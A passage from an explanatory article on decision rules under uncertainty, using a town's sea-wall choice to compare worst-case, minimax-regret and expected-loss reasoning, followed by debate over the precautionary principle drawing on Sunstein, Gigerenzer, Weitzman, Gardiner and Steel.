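|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
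| High wall | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Under the worst-case rule, the town builds the high wall, because that choice has the smallest worst loss. Regret is the difference between a loss and the smallest loss possible in the same circumstances. If a flood comes, a town without a wall loses 100 when it could have lost 30, so its regret is 70. If the town instead minimizes its largest regret, it builds the low wall.

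Minimizing expected loss requires a probability, but perhaps only a rough one. It leads to no wall if the chance of a flood is below 1 in 7, the high wall if the chance is above 2 in 3, and the low wall in between. A planner who knows only that the chance is between 20% and 60% can therefore choose the low wall. At a 5% chance, minimizing expected loss means building no wall, so the three rules give three different choices.

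The worst-case rule ignores even good evidence about probability, so it would choose the high wall even if the chance of a flood were one in a billion. The regret rule can change its answer because of an option that the town doesn't take. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that would leave the town with a loss of 60 without a flood and 5 with one. The smallest possible loss in a flood is now 5, which raises the low wall's largest regret to 35 and leaves the high wall's at 30, so the rule switches to the high wall. Both rules also depend on which events the planner lists, and neither protects against a disaster left out of the table.

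### The risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance because precautions can cause harm too. A regulator who delays a new drug for fear of side effects also withholds it from patients it could have saved. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after September 11 because people drove instead of flying.

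The sea wall example shows the difficulty. If the high wall might collapse in a flood and cause a loss of 120, it has the worst possible outcome, so the worst-case rule now favors the low wall. Weitzman raised the same problem about his own theorem, asking whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally" and how to compare the tail of climate change with the tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

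One reply is to restrict precaution to catastrophes. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided people also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the worst-case rule under stricter conditions. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the outcome the rule guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. He adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes an asteroid strike with a vanishingly small probability. Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, requires consistency, meaning that a standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out because of its side effects.

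These replies answer the objection that precaution forbids everything, but someone still has to judge which threats are realistic, and that takes at least a rough idea of probability. They work best when a precaution requires little sacrifice and its own worst outcome is mild, as with postponing the Challenger launch.

When both action and inaction could be catastrophic, it makes sense to favor the choice that people can reverse if they turn out to be wrong, but that choice can be hard to identify. Weitzman estimates that about 70% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after ten years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so waiting to learn more is partly irreversible. But he also acknowledges that massive investment in other energy sources could prove partly unnecessary, and nobody could recover all of that money.
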